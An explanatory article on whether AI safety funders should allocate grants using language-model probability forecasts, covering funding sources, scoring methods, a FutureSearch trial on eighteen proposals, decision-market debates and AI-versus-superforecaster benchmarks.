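# Should AI safety funders allocate research money using forecasts made by language models?

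## How AI safety research is funded and what a model forecast is

AI safety research is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or pursuing goals nobody gave them. Alignment research is the branch concerned with making a system's goals match what its developers and users intend. AI companies do some safety research themselves. Researchers elsewhere depend mostly on foundations and wealthy donors, who give grants to small nonprofit laboratories, university groups, training programmes and individuals. Grantmakers are the people who investigate proposals and recommend which to fund.

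A model forecast is a language model's estimate of the probability that a stated event will happen, such as a proposed project reaching a particular outcome. Language models can now make such a forecast for a few dollars, and a trial in 2026 covered eighteen open AI safety proposals. Whether funders should use these forecasts to allocate money has become a practical question because funding is growing faster than the number of people who can judge proposals.

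### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and groups into the field) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

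The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn. It recommended $34.33 million in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share at 86%. For years, individuals and very small projects usually applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026, when its parent organisation, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund is a website where anyone can post a public proposal. Donors can fund projects directly or give a budget to "regrantors", who spend it on their own judgement.

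The most complete list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Several of its figures are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Usual route to a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Staff seek out most grantees; some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Advises large donors; occasional calls |
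| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Open applications, outside evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Open applications, outside evaluators |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Calls for research proposals |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Public proposals, individual regrantors |
| Transformative AI Fund (before August 2026, Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Open applications |

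Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which also pays for other work on catastrophic risks. Including the five funders left out of the table, the bulletin's rows total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice in these totals because funders also give to one another.

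Governments pay for a smaller part of the research. Manifund lists the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million that also receives money from AI companies and private foundations. It also lists AI Forge, a programme of two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and robustness.

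Funding is more concentrated than the list suggests. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and is one of the backers of Lightcone Commons. Several funders often support the same group. For example, the research organisation FAR.AI collected over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters.

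### From proposal to grant

At Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, the process usually begins without a proposal. A grantmaker finds a promising person or group, talks to them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the grantmaker investigates further. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, this typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex grants take four to six months. The grantmaker then writes up the case, and managers decide within a week or two. Legal checks and payment follow, and more than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage go through. A forecast therefore has to arrive before the managers decide if it is meant to change the outcome.

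In its 2025 open call on technical AI safety, *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy asked applicants for only 300 words at first, promised a reply within two weeks and aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. It planned to spend $40 million on grants of $50,000 to $5 million each. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped the organisation to make over 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025. They were worth $157 million in total, compared with $46 million the year before.

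By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had simplified its grant approval process further. A typical grant now needs the active approval of one person besides the grantmaker, and Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions leave less time for investigation, which is one reason a quick second opinion might appeal to funders.

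### More money, few grantmakers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Much of that wealth has been promised to charity in some form. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the stake of the company's Public Benefit Fund at about $74 billion. Employees had pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, on which the company would owe roughly $53 billion in matching gifts. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but those pledges are not legally binding.

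Very little of this money has been distributed. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported. The money is also not reserved for AI safety. The likely causes range from global health to animal welfare, and some of the company's first gifts after the fund was announced went to a food bank and a winter shelter in the San Francisco area. Still, a small share would greatly increase the field's funding. One per cent of the Public Benefit Fund's stake is $740 million, more than all the funders in Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025.

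Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grant teams, which leaves each person about $23 million to allocate in 2026. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work. In *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), the founders of grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money, argue that the biggest bottleneck across the ecosystem is grantmaker capacity rather than money. They say each new donor has to find projects through private networks and then repeat an assessment that others have already made.

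Their remedy is a shared profile for every organisation and project, showing how much money it has left and what experienced reviewers think of it. They also hope that AI systems will sort applications, gather background on them and match projects to donors. Anton Makiievskyi paid for the platform's first test, a $1 million round that opened at the end of June 2026. The round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with mostly public applications, three named reviewers and decisions due by 28 July (*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, 2026). It drew 581 applications, which, if split evenly, gave each reviewer more than 190 to assess in about a month. According to Manifund, the reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, and 33 projects received an average of about $30,000 each.

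Not everyone agrees that the main shortage is of grantmakers. EA Funds argues that the field lacks organisations able to hire people and run projects, and a commenter on the round's announcement blamed a lack of great applicants. But reviewers in the round endorsed nearly three times as many applications as the money covered, which suggests that good applicants were not the main shortage, at least for small grants. The disagreement matters here because a model forecast can save hours of assessment but can't start an organisation. Even if grantmakers are scarce, forecasts can help with only part of their work. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, the work competing for "scarce grantmaker time" includes helping new organisations to start, and a forecast about an existing proposal doesn't help with that.

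### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 (it will not happen) and 1 (it will). Somebody must be able to check later whether the event happened. A milestone is a checkable outcome with a date, such as "the group will publish its dataset by 30 June 2027". "The group will make progress" is too vague to check.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for five milestones and all five dates then pass. An outcome of 1 means that the event happened.

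| Invented milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team posts a first paper | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Team releases its code | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Outside group repeats the result | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Named conference accepts the paper | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| AI company adopts the method | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.94 ÷ 5 = 0.188. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

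Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. The forecasts in the table add up to 2.0 and two events happened, which is encouraging, but five cases are far too few to establish calibration. Establishing it requires many forecasts at each level of probability.

Discrimination is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. One way to measure it is to pair each event that happened with each that did not, and count how often the event that happened had the higher forecast. Here it did in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, the repeated result, which happened, had a lower forecast (0.3) than the code release (0.6), which did not. Guessing would get about half the pairs right.

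The Brier score mixes these two qualities. A forecaster who said 0.4 for every milestone would match the overall rate of two in five and score 0.24, but would give a funder no help in choosing between projects. Halving every forecast in the table would keep their order, so discrimination would not change, but the numbers would be much too low and the score would be 0.237. The two scores are almost equal even though the forecasts have opposite faults. Only the second fault can be corrected with arithmetic, by doubling the halved forecasts.

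Brier scores also depend on the questions. If only one project in twenty succeeds, a forecaster who gives every project a 5% chance scores 0.0475. That score looks excellent, but the forecasts are useless for choosing among the projects because they are all the same. A Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score of such a simple rule on the same questions.

A forecast gives a funder the probability of a result, but to decide on a grant, the funder also needs to estimate what the result is worth. Expected value is the probability multiplied by that worth, so a 10% chance of a result worth $2 million has an expected value of 0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000. If the chance is 10% with the grant and 4% without it, the funding effect (the difference between the two probabilities) is 6 percentage points, and the grant adds 0.06 × $2,000,000 = $120,000 of expected value.

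### What an AI forecaster does

An AI forecaster is a language model plus the software that makes it search, read, reason and report a probability. Designs vary, but typically the software gives the model a question with a deadline, such as whether a team will publish a dataset by 30 June 2027, and a rule for deciding the answer. The model writes search queries about the team's earlier projects, staff and funding, and about similar datasets. The software runs the searches and returns pages, and the model picks out the relevant information, often searching again if something is missing.

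Next the model looks for a base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened. If teams like this one met such deadlines in four cases out of ten, 40% is a sensible starting estimate. The model then adjusts for the details of the case, for example by raising the estimate if the team has finished a pilot or lowering it if the lead researcher has a new job. Because results can vary between runs, many systems repeat the process several times, or with different models, and take an average or a median. Some also apply a correction learned from past questions, such as moving every forecast a little away from 50%. The output is a number, usually with a written rationale.

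The forecast depends heavily on what information the searches can find. A grantmaker may know from a phone call that two founders have fallen out, but an AI forecaster limited to public pages will miss it.

### Screening, advising and allocating

A funder could put that number to three quite different uses, and a forecaster good enough for one may be unfit for another.

In screening, software uses the forecast to remove weak proposals before a person reads them. This use of forecasts saves the most reading. According to Manifund, Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new organisations, already automatically discards submissions that are off-topic or appear to be AI-generated, though this doesn't involve forecasting success. A screen must tell proposals apart accurately at the bottom of the range, and its mistakes are hard to notice. If one had wrongly removed a tenth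 of the 33 projects that grantmaking.ai funded, about three would have been lost without any reviewer knowing. A fair assessment would compare the screen's mistakes with those of a tired reviewer reading a 190th application.

When a forecast serves as advice, the grantmaker still reads the proposal and sees the forecast and its reasons beside it. A bad forecast does less damage this way because the grantmaker can overrule it, provided that it has not already influenced how they read the proposal. This use saves little time. The forecast is useful only if it improves some decisions, so an accurate one that repeats what the grantmaker already thought adds nothing.

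In allocation, a formula uses the forecasts to set the size of each grant. SFF already computes grant sizes from numerical judgements, but human evaluators make those judgements and the funder can adjust the result. If model forecasts replaced these judgements, the probabilities would need to be well calibrated, not just good for ranking projects. The funder would also need estimates of the effect of funding and the value of each result, and a way to account for projects that duplicate one another. Errors would directly change grant sizes, and applicants would have a strong incentive to learn what raises their forecasts.

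## Turning a proposal into a forecast

FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecaster, ran the trial on eighteen AI safety proposals in August 2026 and described the method and results in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. A second version of the write-up, *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, discloses at the start that its author works for the company. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, has also granted FutureSearch $606,600 for a public test of how well language models forecast geopolitical events, as announced in *FutureSearch benchmark for language model forecasting*. In the trial, FutureSearch chose the projects, wrote the questions and ran the comparison between its own product and a rival's. It also published all its forecasts with their reasons, which makes the work fairly easy to check.

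### Choosing the projects and the outcome

In late July 2026, FutureSearch searched Manifund, grantmaking.ai, fundraising posts and organisations' websites for proposals, using its own research tool and four copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It found about two dozen, confirmed which were still open on 31 July, and kept 18, each with between $50,000 and $2.9 million left to raise.

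At least one proposal probably should not have been on the list. When the forecaster researched Timaeus, an alignment research group, it found that the group had already merged into a large new nonprofit called Resolution, and that the proposal dated from mid-2024. Finding this counts in the forecaster's favour.

To compare such different projects, FutureSearch needed an outcome that nearly all of them could reach. It reasoned that donors care more about impact than about promised deliverables, but that impact is hard to measure and people disagree about it, so it used uptake as a substitute. For each project, it asked whether a named outsider would, by the end of 2028, take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on work the project produced after 1 August 2026.

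Each project then got its own version. Transluce makes tools for examining how AI systems behave. Its outcome would be met if two leading AI companies or government safety institutes documented their use of those tools in official model evaluations. ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign public statements about the risks of AI. Its target was 250 sitting members of the European Parliament or of national parliaments in the G7 countries other than the United States.

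Before making any forecast, FutureSearch dropped Mox, a community resource, and Doom Debates, which tries to raise public awareness, because neither could be made to fit the question. A funder who worked this way would reject whole kinds of work for suiting the question badly, whatever their merits. The problem could grow if software wrote the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), a FutureSearch paper, estimates that about 96% of its automatically written questions were clear enough to settle, but only after 14,073 drafts had been filtered down to 1,499. Discarding that many drafts does little harm when building a test, but a funder who filtered proposals the same way would be turning away applicants.

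The wording also had a large effect on the forecasts for the projects that stayed in. In most of the rationales FutureSearch published, the main obstacle was the strictness of the criteria, so the forecasts are partly predictions about how governments and companies credit the work they use. Many organisations already used Transluce's tools privately, but companies rarely name such tools in official evaluations. The AI Futures Project's two best-known reports, "AI 2027" and "AI 2040: Plan A", came out before August 2026, so future citations of them would not count.

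The funding effect also depends on the target, and is largest when the target is close to the total the project would reach without the money. FutureSearch estimated that $250,000 would bring ControlAI 25 to 45 extra signatures, and its forecast that ControlAI would reach its target rose from 39% to 54%. Suppose that without the money the final count would average 225, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 90. These invented numbers reproduce the 39%, and adding 35 signatures reproduces the 54%. The same 35 signatures would raise the chance of reaching a target of 150 from 80% to 89%, and a target of 400 from 3% to 6%. The funding effect is therefore 15, 9 or 3 percentage points, depending on the target, even though the donation adds the same number of signatures each time.

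### Three sizes of donation

FutureSearch requested three probabilities for each project, assuming the donor gave nothing, an intermediate sum or the full amount outstanding. The 54 scenarios cost $57, or about $3 per project. The forecaster ran an average of 78 searches and read 39 pages per project. It researched the three options together so that differences between the estimates would reflect the funding rather than chance differences between separate searches. It then compared its answers with a collection of related forecasts, which FutureSearch calls a world model. This comparison usually lowered the estimates slightly, on the grounds that official bodies are slow to adopt outside work and reluctant to credit it.

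A project that gets a donation of $0 may still have money from other donors. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of how an AI system could trust its successors, already had funding through 2026 and another $100,000 arranged. AI Digest, which publishes demonstrations and explanations of AI, could rely on Coefficient Giving. The funding effect in the trial is therefore the effect of one more donation, given what other donors would do.

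The table lists all 18 results in FutureSearch's order, from the largest funding effect to the smallest. The last column shows the effect divided by the amount requested.

| Project | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Sum sought | Chance at $0 → full sum | Effect, points | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 lawmakers sign | $1M | 39% → 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Evitable | 2 politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49M | 57% → 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
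| Apart Research | 2 safety groups build on or cite new research | $820k | 37% → 59% | 22 | 2.7 |
| Token taxes | Official document cites its policy memo | $370k | 41% → 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| Palisade Research | 2 US hearings or official publications cite new findings | $1.13M | 40% → 59% | 19 | 1.7 |
| AI Digest | 3 citations by governments, national media or policy processes | $682k | 47% → 65% | 18 | 2.6 |
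| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2 outside publications build on new research | $400k | 38% → 55% | 17 | 4.3 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | Outside body uses, pilots or cites its proof-of-training work | $2.47M | 11% → 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Foresight Institute AI Nodes | Safety groups adopt 2 outputs | $503k | 16% → 29% | 13 | 2.6 |
| Thane Ruthenis | Recognised safety group adopts his new work | $200k | 21% → 34% | 13 | 6.5 |
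| Abram Demski | 2 safety groups adopt his theory work | $144k | 22% → 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| Transluce | 2 labs or institutes document use of its tools | $1.96M | 21% → 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | Safety groups adopt 2 outputs | $50k | 16% → 26% | 10 | 20.0 |
| Forethought | 2 official policy documents rely on new research | $2.9M | 12% → 21% | 9 | 0.3 |
| AI Futures Project | New materials used in 2 government settings | $456k | 43% → 52% | 9 | 2.0 |
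| PauseAI US | 10 members of Congress sign its letter | $450k | 7% → 15% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Timaeus | 2 safety groups use or extend its methods | $589k | 46% → 49% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tarbell Center | 2 official proceedings cite its journalism | $171k | 78% → 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

Dividing by cost moves ControlAI from first to sixth and Evitable from second to thirteenth. AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme for newcomers, rises to first.

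The intermediate sums also show diminishing returns. ControlAI's first $250,000 buys 6 points per $100,000, but the remaining $750,000 buys only about 2 points per $100,000. A donor with $1 million could give it all to ControlAI for 31 points. Or they could spend $950,000 and get 75 points by paying AI Safety Camp's full request and the intermediate sums for ControlAI, Apart Research, AI Digest, Token taxes, the Center on Long-Term Risk, Ruthenis and Demski.

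But those 75 points come from eight different events, and adding them assumes the events are equally valuable. Nobody has shown that two safety groups adopting a student project is worth as much as 250 lawmakers signing a statement. FutureSearch warns that its order doesn't indicate worth, and dividing by cost doesn't account for differences in worth either.

A funder can divide the amount requested by the forecast probability to find the least the outcome must be worth to justify the grant. For AI Safety Camp, that is $50,000 ÷ 0.10 = $500,000. For ControlAI it is about $3.2 million, and for Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, about $32 million. The funder must still judge whether two official documents relying on Forethought's research would be worth that much. The calculation also assigns all of a project's value to one event, so a theory that turns out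 to be right but has only one adopter by 2028 counts as a failure.

The second order is also fragile because forecast differences that may be noise can move cheap projects to the top or away from it. If the forecast for a fully funded AI Safety Camp is 4 points too high, its gain falls from 20 points per $100,000 to 12. The same error for Forethought would change its gain by only 0.14 points per $100,000.

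### Funding as an act and funding as a clue

A forecast of a grant's effect is useful to a donor only if it estimates what the money would cause. A forecaster asked what will happen "if this project gets funded" may instead describe the cases in which the project ends up with money, and in those cases the project was probably better to begin with.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 projects, half are strong and half are weak. Without a grant, a strong project has a 60% chance of success and a weak one has a 10% chance. A grant raises either chance by 5 percentage points. Funders can partly tell the projects apart, so they fund 40 strong ones and 10 weak ones. On average, 26 strong and 1.5 weak projects succeed among the 50 funded, a rate of 55%. Among the 50 unfunded, 6 strong and 4 weak projects succeed, a rate of 20%. Comparing a project's chance of success "in worlds where it is funded" with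 its chance in worlds where it isn't therefore gives a gap of 35 points, seven times the effect of the grant.

A language model's forecast of what will happen if a policy is adopted can differ from the policy's effect, depending on how the question is worded. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US legislative pause on training the most advanced models before the end of 2026. The answers were 62% with a pause and 8% without. The model gave such a law a 1.5% chance and explained that only a severe shock could bring one about so quickly, and that the shock would also make heavy damage likely. This was a sensible answer to the question, but a policymaker who read only the two numbers would wrongly conclude that a pause would cause disasters.

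FutureSearch's remedy is a paragraph instructing the forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, treat each option as a separate hypothetical and let the rest of the world react realistically. According to FutureSearch, this works when one identifiable person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. The company says grantmaking meets all four conditions almost automatically. It says the method is based on practice rather than theory, and its evidence is that the forecaster's reasoning resembles a good human adviser's. It reports no experiment in which the true effect of a decision was known.

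The trial only partly met the condition about context. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* notes that the published run included no facts about the donor. Those facts matter because the default instructions count other people's reactions as part of the effect. The ControlAI forecast allowed for a large public donation encouraging other funders, which an anonymous gift would not do. Demski's forecast allowed for a large donation displacing later grants. FutureSearch's *Decision* explains that users can replace these assumptions, for example by specifying that no one else would fill the gap. A funder can legitimately define the effect of funding a project in several ways, so it has to specify which one it wants forecast.

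### The argument over decision markets

For years, economists and bloggers have argued about the same confusion in prediction markets. The economist Robin Hanson proposed running two markets on a decision, one for each option, and cancelling the bets on the option not taken. The prices would then show which option leads to the better result. Governing this way is called futarchy. In a 2014 conversation whose notes Open Philanthropy published, Hanson suggested that an aid organisation could use such markets to choose which projects to fund.

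*Prediction Markets are Confounded* objected in 2015 that these prices measure correlation, using an election market as an example. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight illustrated the objection with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, and a bet on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B if the market may learn which kind it is before the decision. If coin B turns out to always land tails, its price will collapse, the organisers will cancel the bets on it and the trader will get the money back.

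A user of Manifold, a prediction market site, tried this. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid coin B up to about 90%, but says the set-up was too artificial to justify rejecting the whole idea.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepted that coin B's price was badly biased. He argued that such bias occurs only when information arrives after people set the price and before the decision. He proposed letting insiders trade and announcing the moment of decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a market approves.

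Grantmaking often follows the order that Hanson warns against. An early forecast uses the public proposal, the grantmaker then spends weeks gathering private information, and the decision reflects what they learned. A forecaster who expects this will treat funding as evidence that the grantmaker learned something favorable. Funders could reduce the problem by repeating the forecast at the end of the investigation, with the grantmaker's notes included.

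*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market can create the bias even without outside information. In its example, a market decides whether to build a giant bronze bull costing half a billion dollars. The statue is a waste, but traders may expect it to be approved only in prosperous times, so the price of "approve" rises and the bull gets built. Making 5% of decisions at random would shrink this bias by only a twentieth. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes deciding perhaps one case in a thousand at random and settling bets only in those cases. Critics reply that a rich bidder could then keep a price high at little risk.

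An AI forecaster places no bets, so the worries about rich bidders don't apply to it. It still has to distinguish what a decision causes from what the decision reveals, and some evidence suggests that this distinction matters in practice. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. The features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. The bronze bull essay suggests that employees saw a decision to test a feature as a sign that it had hidden merit. That is plausible but unproven, since Ford may have cancelled some of those bets instead of settling them.

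The difference also affects how to train or score a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster can't tell the strong projects from the weak ones in the example of 100 projects. It should then give each project a 40% chance of succeeding if funded, the average of 65% and 15%. But 55% of the projects that funders chose succeed. Judged on those grants alone, a forecaster with the right causal answer looks 15 points too pessimistic, while one that treats funding as evidence that a project is strong looks perfectly calibrated. Training on past grants could therefore teach a model to treat funding as evidence of strength when it should be estimating the effect of funding.

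*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that, when a forecast determines the choice, no scoring rule can fully reward honesty about the option not taken. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises the known solution, which Chen and colleagues worked out in 2014. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and adjusts the scores for those chances. A funder using this method would sometimes have to let a lottery decide which proposals to fund.

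### Comparison with an ordinary AI agent

FutureSearch gave Claude Code three of the proposals with the same outcomes, criteria, sums and background, along with its own instructions about treating the donation as an act. The comparison therefore mainly tests research and judgement.

| Project | FutureSearch, at $0 | Claude Code, at $0 |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 28% |
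| Transluce | 21% | 25% |

Claude accepted ControlAI's figures of more than 125 supporters in the UK parliament and more than 30 in Canada. FutureSearch's forecaster applied the criteria and counted only 120 to 130 who qualified. Reaching 250 from that count takes about 4.3 new signatures a month, compared with 3.3 from 155. Claude also described an evaluation of ControlAI's campaign as independent, although a disclaimer at the top said its authors overlapped with ControlAI's staff.

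Claude researched the GPAI Policy Lab better than FutureSearch's forecaster did. The lab wants to build a way for AI developers to prove how they trained a model. Claude found that the lab's chief executive sits on the scientific panel advising the EU on its AI Act, and that enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, which could create demand for the lab's tools. The forecaster missed both facts. FutureSearch disclosed this, but its published forecast is still 11%.

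For Transluce, both found that recent reports from AI companies didn't mention its tools, and their estimates were close.

These three cases show how much the forecasters can disagree, but they can't establish which forecaster is better, especially since the seller of one forecaster ran the test. The two baselines for the GPAI Policy Lab differ by 17 points, which is more than the 16 points FutureSearch forecasts that $2.47 million would add. A funder would learn more from finding out why the forecasters disagree than from averaging their numbers.

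FutureSearch also warns that its rationales can contain errors, and it checked the most important claims only for these three projects. Nobody contacted the applicants. Because the forecaster focuses on whether the stated event will happen, it may give little weight to a warning sign that would worry a donor but hardly changes the probability.

### Waiting for the results

FutureSearch bases its confidence on its forecaster's record with thousands of other questions. The 18 forecasts can't be scored until they resolve. Because a failure can't be confirmed until the end of 2028, the first results will all be successes and will make the forecasts look too low.

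Someone will also have to decide whether each outcome meets the terms of the forecast question. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A name on that letter counts towards the 250 only if it also appears on one of ControlAI's own statements. Bosse and colleagues estimated that their software settled about 5% of questions wrongly, and those were mostly news questions with deadlines less than three months away. Deciding whether a group has "substantively" built on a piece of alignment theory will probably be harder.

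Even with perfect records, the donor would learn little about the effects of funding. The forecasts imply about 5.9 successes among the 18 projects if the donor gives nothing and 8.5 if the donor pays every request, at a total cost of $15.8 million. If the outcomes are independent, the actual number of successes without funding would typically differ from 5.9 by 1.8 through chance alone. Eight successes would therefore be unsurprising whether or not the money made a difference. The donor will also see each project's outcome at only one of the three funding levels.

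## How accurate AI forecasters are on world events

Until the 18 grant forecasts resolve, the case for trusting them depends on AI forecasters' record elsewhere, mostly on questions about politics, economics and business. On such questions, the best systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters by the end of 2026. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that these systems now equal or beat top humans. The evidence comes mainly from two public tests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, and most of it concerns events that were only weeks or months away.

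### ForecastBench and the 2024 superforecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test with two kinds of question, dataset questions and market questions. Software writes the dataset questions from templates and public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events. The test compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

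In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, because models have an advantage on questions that mostly require looking up data and working out base rates.

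The p-value for Cassi's system overall was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to show a difference in accuracy, but that doesn't prove the forecasters are equally good. The institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

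The human forecasts are also old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, an advantage of 0.017. Cassi's advantage on its own questions was 0.022. The 95% intervals for these advantages, 0.002 to 0.035 and 0.006 to 0.040, overlap almost completely.

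The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the institute is comparing steadily improving AI forecasters with a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But the institute admits that the snapshot is a problem, and the point about teamwork is a good one because earlier randomised trials found that teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. An AI that matches the superforecasters on ForecastBench may therefore still be less accurate than a superforecasting team at its best. Few funders would hire such a team for each proposal, though, since Alexander estimates that this would take thousands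 of dollars and several weeks. The realistic alternative to an AI forecast is usually a busy grantmaker's own guess.

Comparing ForecastBench scores from different months can mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. By August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi had 76.6, although the superforecasters' forecasts and their advantage over the market had not changed. Dominus attributed the entire fall in the superforecasters' score to the scale, which shifts as harder questions enter the pool.

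### FutureEval

The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which people enter AI forecasters ("bots") in a tournament. For each tournament, ten professional human forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus then combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another.

A head-to-head score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the teams gave the actual outcome. Suppose the professionals gave a 60% chance to an event that then happened. A score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

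| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The intervals up to spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, and the last interval in the table was calculated from that p-value. The average gap is tiny compared with how much scores vary between questions. A modest lead for either side is still possible, such as the professionals giving 60% to events that the bots give 56.5%.

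The bots showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals in the first four seasons, but most of the gap disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. De Neufville (2026) described changing his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He had written in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in August 2026 a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to both. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

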